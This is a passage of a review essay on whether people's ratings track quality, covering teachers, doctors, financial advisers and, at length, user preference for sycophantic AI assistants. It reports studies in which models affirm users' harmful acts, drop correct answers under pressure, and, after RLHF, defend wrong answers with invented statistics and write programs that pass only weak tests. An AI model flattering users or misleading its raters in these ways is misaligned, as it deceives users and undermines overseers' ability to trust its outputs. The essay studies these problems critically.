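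Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. The professors saw the exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have kept closely to what it covered, while the more experienced ones taught a broader course that helped students later. Students whose professors drilled them for the exam may also have picked up bad study habits. Others may have worked harder in later courses to make up for a poor calculus grade.

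In the model, W can stand for anything that raters can see and like, such as warmth or good preparation for next month's exam. If W is negatively correlated with quality, higher ratings can go with lower quality. At v = 9, this happens when the correlation is below −.33. At v = 0.25, no correlation is strong enough to cause it, because raters see too much of the quality themselves.

The Air Force result comes from only one subject at one unusual institution, and the effects are small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' calculus scores by about 0.6 percentage points. The apparent conflict between good calculus results and good later results rests on an estimate that Carrell and West could not distinguish from zero. An earlier version of their paper, which covered all subjects, described ratings as poor predictors of later achievement, which is a milder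 finding than a negative correlation.

Carrell and West's figures also give some reason to be careful with the near-zero correlations in the meta-analysis. If professors differ so little in their effect on exam scores, the average score of a 20-student section mostly reflects which students are in it and whatever else affected it. A rough calculation from their estimates suggests that even a perfect rating of the professor would correlate only about .21 with the section's average score. This maximum is uncertain, and it would be higher where professors differ more. A correlation of .12 therefore doesn't prove that students are very poor judges of teaching. But the studies that allowed for ability are consistent with a correlation of at most about .07, a third of the maximum.

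### Doctors

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. Four of the five satisfaction questions asked how often doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with the patient. The fifth asked for an overall score out of ten. The researchers compared these answers with the patients' use of health care the following year and, for 36,428 of them, with deaths over an average of 3.9 years.

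The most satisfied quarter of patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and 8.8% higher spending than the least satisfied quarter, after adjustment for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of care. They were slightly less likely to visit an emergency department, but their risk of death was 26% higher (confidence interval 5% to 53%).

Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that do little good and sometimes do harm. They cite research in which patients were more satisfied when doctors gave them what they asked for, and in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order needless scans for back pain. If so, the ratings gave doctors a reason to provide poor care, as well as failing to reveal it.

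*Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* casts doubt on this explanation. The study grouped patients by how much low-value care their primary care doctors' patients received, and the groups with more of it did not give meaningfully better ratings. Doctors may give in to patients without gaining much approval. Fenton and colleagues themselves cite evidence that doctors can refuse a request and keep the patient satisfied if they take the underlying worry seriously, although this requires longer visits.

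The finding that the most satisfied patients had a higher death rate has also been challenged. The obvious objection is that very sick patients depend on their doctors, feel grateful and die sooner. Fenton and colleagues had anticipated this. The most satisfied patients reported better health than the rest, and leaving out the sickest patients raised the extra risk of death from 26% to 44%.

A larger study made the result harder to explain. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), three of the original four researchers returned to the same survey with data on 92,952 adults, 907 of whom died within two years. When they adjusted only for characteristics such as age, sex and income, satisfaction was not detectably related to death. When they also adjusted for how healthy patients said they were, the most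 satisfied quarter had a 57% higher risk of death than the least satisfied. This pattern appeared only in women.

One possible explanation is that some people rate everything generously, including their own health. A generous rater who calls her health "good" is probably sicker than a harsh rater who says the same. Comparing people with the same self-rated health would then make the satisfied ones look more likely to die, whatever their doctors did. Jerant and colleagues also suspect that the characteristics of the more satisfied women, not their care, explain the result.

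Xu and colleagues (2014), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, separated deaths that medical care might have prevented from those it could not. Using the same survey for 2000 to 2005, they found the link between satisfaction and death only among the deaths that care could not have prevented. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that pleasing patients raises their risk of death. But the test wasn't very sensitive. Only 21% of the 1,287 deaths, or about 270, were preventable, according to slides by Hays, who criticises the 2012 study on several grounds. Patients' opinions were also unstable. Over half of the patients had moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale a year later, and over half of the deaths came more than two years after the rating.

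Other research finds that satisfied patients do better. *Validation of the person-centred coordinated care experience questionnaire (P3CEQ)* summarises research that consistently links good patient experiences with safer and more effective care across many diseases and settings. *Racial and ethnic disparities in self-reported general and mental health status* describes a lung cancer study in which White, Hispanic and Asian patients who reported better experiences with their specialists had a lower risk of death. Like the 2012 study, these comparisons can't easily show what caused what, since recovering patients may think better of their doctors.

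Still, a positive link is plausible, because a doctor's manner can affect how well treatment works. Satisfied patients are more likely to follow medical advice, and they may be more open about their symptoms. The model treats warmth and quality as separate, but in medicine they overlap. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to ask patients about their doctors' manner, but the answers don't measure technical skill. In one study that Fenton and colleagues cite, older patients' satisfaction had no association with the technical quality of their care. The evidence that satisfaction is dangerous is weak, and the case for using it to judge whether a diagnosis was right is also weak.

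### Financial advisers

Financial advisers have an extra reason to agree with a client's mistakes when those mistakes earn them money. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent advisers trained actors who posed as clients with different investment portfolios. Some acted out errors that generate fees, such as chasing whatever had recently gone up. Others held large amounts of their employer's shares, or a sensible mix of low-cost index funds, neither of which earns an adviser much.

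Schoar's statement for a *Middle Class Economics Forum* (2015) summarizes more than 250 visits to advisers in and around Boston. On average, the advisers failed to correct clients' errors and exaggerated those that made expensive products easier to sell. They encouraged index funds in only 7.5% of the visits and strongly pushed actively managed funds in 50%. If they mentioned fees, they usually played them down.

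The visits with the sensible portfolio suggest that pay, more than a wish to please, drove what looks like sycophancy here. Advisers tried to move those clients out of cheap funds and into costly ones, whereas an adviser who only wanted to please would have congratulated them. Advisers agreed with clients when agreement helped the sale and disagreed when it didn't, and a client with no knowledge of finance could not tell whether either response was good advice.

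The researchers judged the advice by the standard view in finance that an ordinary investor should hold low-cost index funds. They did not track anyone's returns, which would have taken years and produced results that depended heavily on luck. The visits took place in one metropolitan area, and an adviser might be slower to correct a stranger than an established client. These limits don't make it likely that the advice was good, since advisers steered people away from portfolios that needed no fixing.

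Schoar worries that honest advisers struggle to compete when customers are poorly informed, because a less scrupulous rival can always promise more. This is the credence-goods problem, and telling customers about the conflict of interest may do little to solve it. Germany made advisers explain at the start of a session how they earn their money, and Schoar reports no noticeable effect. In the Boston visits, advisers with a legal duty to act in the client's interest did give better and less biased advice, although advisers who take on that duty may already differ from those who don't.

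### Where ratings do track quality

Ratings did reflect some real differences in quality. The Air Force students gave higher ratings to the professors who prepared them best for the calculus exam. Patients in the study of low-value care noticed disorganised practices. Where doctors provided the most low-value care, patients scored the punctuality of appointments about 0.45 points lower on a ten-point scale, a large gap for surveys of this kind. In Cohen's analysis, ratings of full-time lecturers matched achievement more closely when students already knew their final grades.

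In each case, the raters had either experienced the thing itself or learned something about the result. Patients who wait 40 minutes know that the doctor is late, even if she is charming when she arrives. Calculus students get marks during the course and can tell whether the lectures helped with the problems. Knowing the final grade is a more doubtful example, because it gives students information about how much they learned, but those with a good grade may simply have used their ratings to thank the lecturer for it. Cohen's result may also have shrunk when corrected for small studies, as many others from that collection did.

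When raters can see only part of a job, people can improve their ratings by putting more effort into that part and less into the rest. Students could see whether a professor was preparing them for the exam, but not whether they would understand aeronautics two years later. A professor who wanted good ratings therefore had reason to spend more time on the exam, even though the ratings were accurate about what students could see.

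More specific questions don't solve this problem unless the rater can observe the answer. The Air Force students were asked a specific question, "Amount you learned", and their answers still favoured professors whose students later struggled. Patients can report whether a doctor's explanation was easy to understand, but usually not whether it was correct.

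## Do users rate agreeable AI assistants above accurate ones?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people can favour agreement over truth when they vote on answers. They analysed 15,000 votes between pairs of answers, which Anthropic had collected for training. Other things being equal, matching the user's views made an answer more likely to win and was one of the best predictors of a vote. Truthful answers also gained votes, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%. In a second test, raters compared persuasive answers that endorsed a misconception with answers that explained why it was wrong. They mostly preferred the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false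 answer higher 45% of the time. The raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so the test measured how well bystanders recognise a convincing falsehood and didn't show how users react to being contradicted. Later researchers found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement in votes, and began running experiments on users.

### How strongly votes favour agreement

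In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined Anthropic's votes along with two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask two models a question and vote for one of the answers. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. An AI grader rated every answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement.

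Most often, the winning and losing answers agreed with the user to the same degree. When they differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and on Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. A 59% win rate corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.36 in the Bradley-Terry formula.

These averages include many cases where the user was right, so they don't measure sycophancy. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by about 14 percentage points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena's. Invalid claims about moral or personal matters are a better test. For those, the margin was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won.

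The strongest preference for unwarranted agreement came from people voting on answers to their own questions, perhaps because only they had a personal interest in the verdict. But the two answers on Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, which differ in many ways besides agreeableness.

Higher stakes did not consistently change users' preference for agreeable answers either. As users' claims became more consequential, the overall margin for agreeable answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data. If people valued agreement only because it is pleasant, their preference for it should have weakened as mistakes became more serious, but that happened only in Anthropic's data.

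Votes on personal advice suggest that people may reward a comforting manner more than agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared the winning and losing answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The winning answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

### What happens when an assistant takes the user's side

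Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often assistants side with users. They gave 11 models a total of 11,587 prompts. Some were ordinary requests for advice, and some described harmful acts such as forging a signature. Another 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong.

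On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The 49% is probably a gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was 0% by design and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. The rates also leave out answers that didn't explicitly take a side. For the median model, this left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions in the calculation.

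Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, having registered their analyses in advance. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. One (804 people) also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The other (801 people) varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an affirming or a disapproving chatbot for eight rounds.

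The table shows how much the affirming replies changed participants' answers on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving ones.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
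| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Affirmation raised rated quality by 9% to 15% in relative terms. In the live chat and the experiment that varied style, it also raised the two kinds of trust by 6% to 9% and the stated likelihood of returning by 13%. It changed participants' view of the dispute much more than their view of the adviser. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

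The experiment that varied style separated tone from agreement, and its results suggest that participants responded mainly to the adviser's verdict rather than its tone. A warm style had no reliable effect on rated quality, trust in the adviser's ability or the likelihood of returning. Affirmation increased trust in the adviser's integrity, and the only detectable effect of a warm style was to make that increase smaller.

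However, Cheng and colleagues compared only approving and disapproving replies. They left out a neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore can't show whether users reward an assistant for backing them or penalise it for criticising them.

The experiments also lacked an answer that anyone could check. The Reddit majority stood in for the truth in the imagined disputes, and in the live chats nobody knew who had been right. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked for ambiguous conflicts so that participants' beliefs could change. The affirming chatbot must sometimes have been correct. The experiments show that users rate agreement above criticism, but an assistant that criticises is not necessarily more accurate.

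### A more accurate assistant with lower ratings

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. They told the objective version to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. They told the mildly sycophantic version to affirm the user first and raise any concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic version never to say that the user was wrong. The baseline had no added instructions.

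The four versions did about equally well on a standard set of knowledge questions, each getting 53% or 54% right. They differed greatly on a separate set of questions, on which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

Naveed and Fain then asked 200 people to talk with one of the versions about three policy topics: content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the assistant after each conversation. The last two columns of the table show how far each version's ratings exceeded those of the objective version on five-point scales, after statistical adjustment.

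| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The objective version also scored 0.52 lower than the baseline on trust. Participants still gave it an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. A company that picked the version with the highest ratings would have rejected the objective version, even though it best resisted error.

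The strongly sycophantic version's accuracy under pressure was 51 points lower than the baseline's, but ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust didn't differ reliably between the two. This may be partly because the baseline already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. Its ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a quarter-point difference in ratings.

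People talked to each version for about the same length of time, 3.3 to 3.6 exchanges per topic. This is weak evidence about engagement because the instructions asked for at least four exchanges and told participants to finish after about six or seven. Participants were about equally likely to change their opinions whichever version they spoke to. They lost confidence in their opinion more often with the objective version (13.9% of discussions) than with the baseline (3.6%), but this result became uncertain after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

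In a second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. Those with the objective version added about 15 words per email, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one. Their final emails got no better grades from an AI model, and the number of exchanges again didn't differ. Greater resistance to error therefore had no visible benefit when participants wanted help with their own work. But the emails were short and fairly easy, so a more demanding task might have given a different result.

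### Why the ratings fell

Naveed and Fain call the difference between accuracy and ratings an "accuracy-approval gap". The name suggests that users gave lower ratings because the assistant was more accurate, but the study can't show that accuracy was the cause.

The main reason is that the study measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The 81.9% comes from factual questions that no participant saw. The ratings come from conversations about topics such as the four-day week, on which reasonable people disagree. Participants never saw the objective version keep a correct answer or the sycophantic version abandon one, so they had no chance to rate either for accuracy. The study shows that the same instructions made the model more accurate on the factual questions and less popular in the conversations.

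The instructions also changed several things at once. Besides resisting pressure, the objective version had to skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers short and point out flaws in the user's reasoning unasked. The sycophantic versions had to be warm and supportive. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of agreement from those of tone. The objective version fell furthest behind on respect, which seems most likely to depend on manner. It was instructed to be respectful, but a person who hears about every gap in her argument in a few clipped sentences may not feel respected.

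Participants may have trusted the objective version less partly because it said it might be wrong. It had to acknowledge uncertainty with phrases such as "I am not certain, but...", while the mildly sycophantic version had to sound confident and play down uncertainty. That would be a problem for anyone who wants honest assistants, but it would be separate from any effect of agreement.

When Cheng and colleagues varied style in an experiment, the verdict affected ratings even when the style stayed the same, which makes it less likely that tone explains everything. But their participants were told whether they had behaved badly towards someone, which is more personal than hearing an argument against a plastics ban. Tone could matter more when the disagreement is less hurtful.

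### When agreement doesn't raise trust

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that users can get too much agreement from a chatbot. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much of a cash sum to share with a stranger. Participants made some decisions alone and others after talking for a few minutes to a chatbot. The chatbot was either set up to resemble ordinary consumer assistants or instructed to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. Even the ordinary chatbot was one-sided, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

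Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less inclined to use it again, though this difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). They knew that their answer about using it again might decide which chatbot they got later.

Ratings here roughly matched the quality of the help. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. The more sycophantic one reduced them by less, although that difference wasn't significant in every analysis. Participants also rated its help lower, even though they felt more certain of their decisions after talking to it.

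This result may differ from Cheng and colleagues' because the two teams compared different levels of agreeableness. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot about as affirming as commercial models with one that disapproved. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which they found to be about average when they checked 54 other models, with an unusually agreeable one. Ratings may rise as an assistant goes from critical to typically agreeable and then level off or fall. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as users want, and the ratings of Naveed and Fain's four versions are consistent with this.

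Agreement may also backfire when users notice it. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) ran an experiment in which 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants guessed each answer and could then consult a chatbot before giving a final one, though they had to consult it for the first question. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 consulted it every time and followed its answers, compared with 29 of the 50 with a version built to agree with them.

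Carro notes that the agreement was highly exaggerated, so the result may not apply to subtler flattery. She also excluded 41% of participants, some because the sycophantic chatbot had mistakenly given them an accurate answer. Those exclusions made the remaining conversations more blatantly sycophantic. Participants who followed the chatbot didn't necessarily trust it, because it repeated their own guesses and following it only meant keeping them. Among the participants who never learned the correct answers, 16 followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout, but 15 of those 16 said its responses weren't reliable or accurate.

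Compliments seem to make people suspicious of agreement, which may explain why only the complimentary version of Sun's agreeing chatbot lost trust. When the chatbot complimented participants, they found it less authentic if it moved towards their view of self-driving cars than if it kept giving both sides (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale). Without compliments, participants found the agreeing chatbot slightly more authentic (4.09 against 3.71). One participant compared the complimentary, agreeing chatbot to a "yes man", and 26 expressed scepticism about it. By contrast, a man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone thought it did so because he was making good points.

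Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect of style. Affirmation increased trust in the adviser's integrity, but less so when the adviser had a warm manner. In both experiments, an assistant that agreed in a friendly way seemed less honest than one that agreed in a plain voice. Sun's evidence is fragile, however. Participants rated the complimentary chatbots only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81), and the effect on trust is an indirect one, estimated through perceived authenticity, not a difference between the groups' trust scores.

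People can also respond to flattery without being persuaded by it. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 British participants gave their opinions on feminism, most of them in spoken conversations of about ten minutes with GPT-4o. The model was sycophantic in nearly all the conversations, and this was related to how participants experienced them but not to whether they changed their minds. However, Frantzi and colleagues didn't assign sycophancy at random, and an effect is hard to detect when nearly every conversation is sycophantic.

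### Do users knowingly prefer wrong answers?

A user who wants the truth can still mark down an accurate assistant for disagreeing with them. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and is 80% sure that she was in the right. She knows that good advisers judge such quarrels correctly 90% of the time and poor ones 60% of the time, and she thinks a new assistant is equally likely to be either. If it says she was right, she should raise her estimate that it is a good adviser from 50% to 57%. If it says she was wrong, she should lower it to 37%. She is using her belief about the quarrel as evidence about the adviser, so the surer she is that she was right, the more she should lower her estimate when it disagrees.

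Her reasoning works only if the assistant would give her sister the same verdict. Naveed and Fain tested this with 1,591 pairs of posts that described one conflict from opposite sides. The strongly sycophantic version told both parties that they weren't at fault in 63% of the pairs, compared with 25% for the baseline and 19% for even the objective version. If an assistant sides with whoever is asking, its agreement is no evidence of competence, and a user who knew this would give it no credit for agreeing.

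Many users apparently credit an agreeable assistant with competence. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, Cheng and colleagues' participants considered the affirming and disapproving assistants equally objective. If they had knowingly chosen flattery over honest advice, they should have rated the affirming one as less objective. Together with their greater trust in its ability, this suggests that they mistook agreement for competence and didn't only enjoy being agreed with. That enjoyment probably plays a part too. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people who chose a sycophantic assistant over two alternatives mostly said that it understood them or was easy to talk to, not that its advice was the most useful.

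These experiments support only the conclusion that approval can fall as an assistant gets better at resisting error. They don't show that users prefer answers they know to be wrong. To show that, researchers would have to tell people which answer was correct and find that they still preferred the other one. The closest test was in Carro's study, where half the participants learned the correct answer after each question. Among them, trust fell significantly after they used the sycophantic chatbot.

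## Does the preference weaken when users can check the answer?

People quickly lose trust in a chatbot when someone shows them that it was wrong. Giving them a way to check its answers lowers their trust much less, because many don't use it and some who see a bad result don't blame the assistant. These findings come from experiments that each cover part of the question, and no study seems to have tested directly whether checking weakens the preference for agreeable answers.

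A direct test would show all participants the same two answers to a question, one agreeable and wrong, the other blunt and correct. It would give a random half of them an easy way to check, such as the right page of a textbook, and then compare the two groups' ratings. If the preference comes from mistaking agreement for quality, it should mostly disappear in the group that can check. A simple taste for agreement should remain, although it would count for less relative to quality, as in the noisy-quality model.

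The random assignment is essential because users who check answers already trust chatbots less, and a chemistry question differs from a question about a marriage in many ways besides how easy it is to check. Carro's experiment came fairly close, but her chatbot's agreement was so exaggerated that many participants distrusted it even without learning the answers.

### What happens when people learn the answer

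In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. Participants rated the chatbot, then rated it again after the researchers told them whether its answer was right.

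At first, participants could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on a five-point scale and of wrong ones at 3.63, and their trust in the chatbot differed by only 0.08 standard deviations. Once they knew which answers were correct, the difference in trust grew to 1.94 standard deviations.

Many participants also saw a label showing the chatbot's confidence, such as "high confidence" or "85%". Among them, high confidence raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points compared with low confidence, as much as being right did. After the researchers revealed the truth, neither the kind of label nor its presence still made a detectable difference. However, a high-confidence wrong answer reduced trust in the chatbot more than a low-confidence wrong answer did.

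People seem to have relied on these labels only until they had something better. Friendliness might lose its influence in the same way, but Warren and colleagues didn't vary it. There is reason to expect a difference, because people may still enjoy a friendly answer after learning that it is wrong, and a confidence label has no such appeal. The researchers reminded participants of the verdict just before asking for the second rating, which probably made the change larger than it would be in ordinary use.

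The result for the physics question suggests that being able to work out the answer isn't enough, and that people need to know it already. The wrong answer multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing, so anyone who remembered the school formula could have caught the error. Yet among participants who saw a confidence label, the difference between how accurate they thought the right and wrong answers were did not vary detectably across the questions about the block, the plant and the drug. However, participants had nothing to gain from checking the calculation, and a student with homework to hand in might check more carefully.

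### Users who could check and don't

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Almost 95% said they checked a chatbot's answers sometimes but not always, and only 14 said they always did. People may overstate how careful they are, so a record of what they do is more useful.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, made such a record with a browser extension. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen, and the chatbot was wrong half the time. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, and others had a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could click a button to search the web, or use any other source.

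Of the participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and a smaller group opened one for only some questions. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Their general trust in chatbots had a strong effect, and the most trusting people checked least.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants with the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer, after adjustment for other factors. A warm tone may therefore mislead people even when they can easily use a search engine. This evidence is not strong, because the effect only just reached significance (p = 0.03) and warmth did not detectably reduce the number of correct answers. When the chatbot was right, warmth increased agreement by almost as much, although that result narrowly missed significance. Warmth may make people more inclined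 to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong.

Even when users are free to check an answer, checking it may be hard. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict, such as which country has the most forest per person. Participants who opened more ordinary web pages were not detectably more accurate, but those who consulted more AI sources were. The study therefore can't show whether warmth would still have an effect if answers were easy to check. Searching can even make people less accurate. Yazan and colleagues cite five earlier experiments in which people who searched online about false or misleading news articles became 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

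Links in an answer don't lead to much checking either. The chatbot was instructed to always give its sources, but those links made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. Links may mainly reassure users. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed felt that a link made it seem that the chatbot had really done research. Another took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't have to. In the experiment itself, showing source icons often made no difference compared with showing nothing.

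Explanations have a similar weakness. In earlier fact-checking research described by Yazan and colleagues, people who read ChatGPT's explanations were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall. But wrong explanations made them less accurate.

### When users see a bad result but don't blame the assistant

Users can sometimes see whether the work succeeded without having to check it. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty models, each with four planted errors. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one model and a less sycophantic one for the other. When a student misdiagnosed a fault, the highly sycophantic chatbot tended to agree, while the other tended to correct the mistake. The two chatbots were about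 equally accurate when students asked open questions that contained no mistake.

The students did much better with the less sycophantic chatbot. On average, they made 49% of the possible improvement from the faulty model's score to the score with all the errors fixed, compared with 5% when using the sycophantic one. The researchers coded students as relying on unhelpful advice in about 47% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other.

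Yet the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When an interviewer asked whether they had noticed any difference, half said no. Five had noticed other differences, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations, and only seven described anything like agreeableness.

The students could run their code at any time to see how well the model performed, and they reported less improvement after working with the sycophantic chatbot. But this didn't detectably lower their ratings of its helpfulness. In interviews, several students attributed the difference to their own questions, which may explain the ratings. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Users who see a failure still have to work out whether they or the chatbot caused it, which is difficult when the chatbot has built on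 their own idea.

The study had only 24 students, so it could have missed a moderate difference in ratings. Each student also spent just 10 to 15 minutes with each model, and people who use the same assistant for months have more chances to spot a pattern. Even so, the result casts doubt on the hope that seeing outcomes will be enough to correct users' ratings.

Another student told the less sycophantic chatbot that the model wasn't overfitting (fitting its training data so closely that it does badly on new data). The chatbot correctly disagreed, but the student ignored its advice, still believed there was no overfitting, and rated the chatbot low on reliability for disagreeing.

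Users notice blatant agreement. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people read replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Their trust in the AI and their opinion of its competence rose as the replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the replies became openly sycophantic. These readers could detect flattery from the wording alone, whereas Bo and colleagues' students had fewer cues because their chatbot mostly just accepted a wrong diagnosis and helped them act on it.

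### Does expertise help?

If people prefer agreeable assistants because they can't judge the answers, experts should show less of this preference in their own field. Few researchers have compared experts with lay people, and the results so far don't clearly support that prediction.

In Bo and colleagues' study, students who knew more about machine learning were no more likely to notice the sycophancy. But none of them was an expert, so the study compared beginners with slightly more advanced beginners. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it, so feeling familiar with a topic is evidently different from knowing it. But people who understood more about how chatbots work gave more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong.

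In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists rated answers to mental health questions without being told which came from licensed therapists and which from language models. Both groups rated the models' answers higher on every quality measured, so professional training did not remove the preference. However, the qualities included clarity, encouragement and respect, on which the models may actually have done better. The questions also had no agreed correct answers that therapists could have used to check the responses.

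Skilled people can still misjudge answers if they are short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using a reward model, affects raters' judgements. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers about long passages, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each of its programs. The raters earned more for correct judgements, so they had no reason to favour an answer just because it was pleasant.

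After training, the raters approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the reading answers and 14 points more of the programs, although the share that was actually correct hardly rose. They also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and reward model | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
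| Reading, reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model was better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing authoritative-sounding statistics. Its faulty programs often passed the few simple tests that raters had time to write.

Two years on, this evidence looks weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the original code. During training, it cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it did not give the reward model the passages at all. Training under these conditions can teach a model to sound right but not to answer correctly.

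Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two reading set-ups, supplying the full passages, switching to a newer model and making some smaller changes. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. They did not repeat the human ratings or rerun the programming task. They accept that training on human approval can in principle reward misleading answers, but argue that Wen and colleagues' figures probably exaggerate how much this happens in a normal training set-up.

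The failed replication suggests that checking matters, although the judge was a reward model, not a person. Its scores led the model being trained towards the truth only when the reward model could compare an answer with the passage. But the model being trained also got its passages back at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better-informed judge.

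### Questions about faith and relationships

Some answers are impossible for anyone to check. A tenant can't tell what her lease means, but a court could settle it. No authority could settle whether her sister was right to feel hurt, and an assistant she asks has heard only one side. The personal conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and Naveed and Fain's policy topics were questions of this kind.

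Assistants seem to flatter users most on such questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to examine about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

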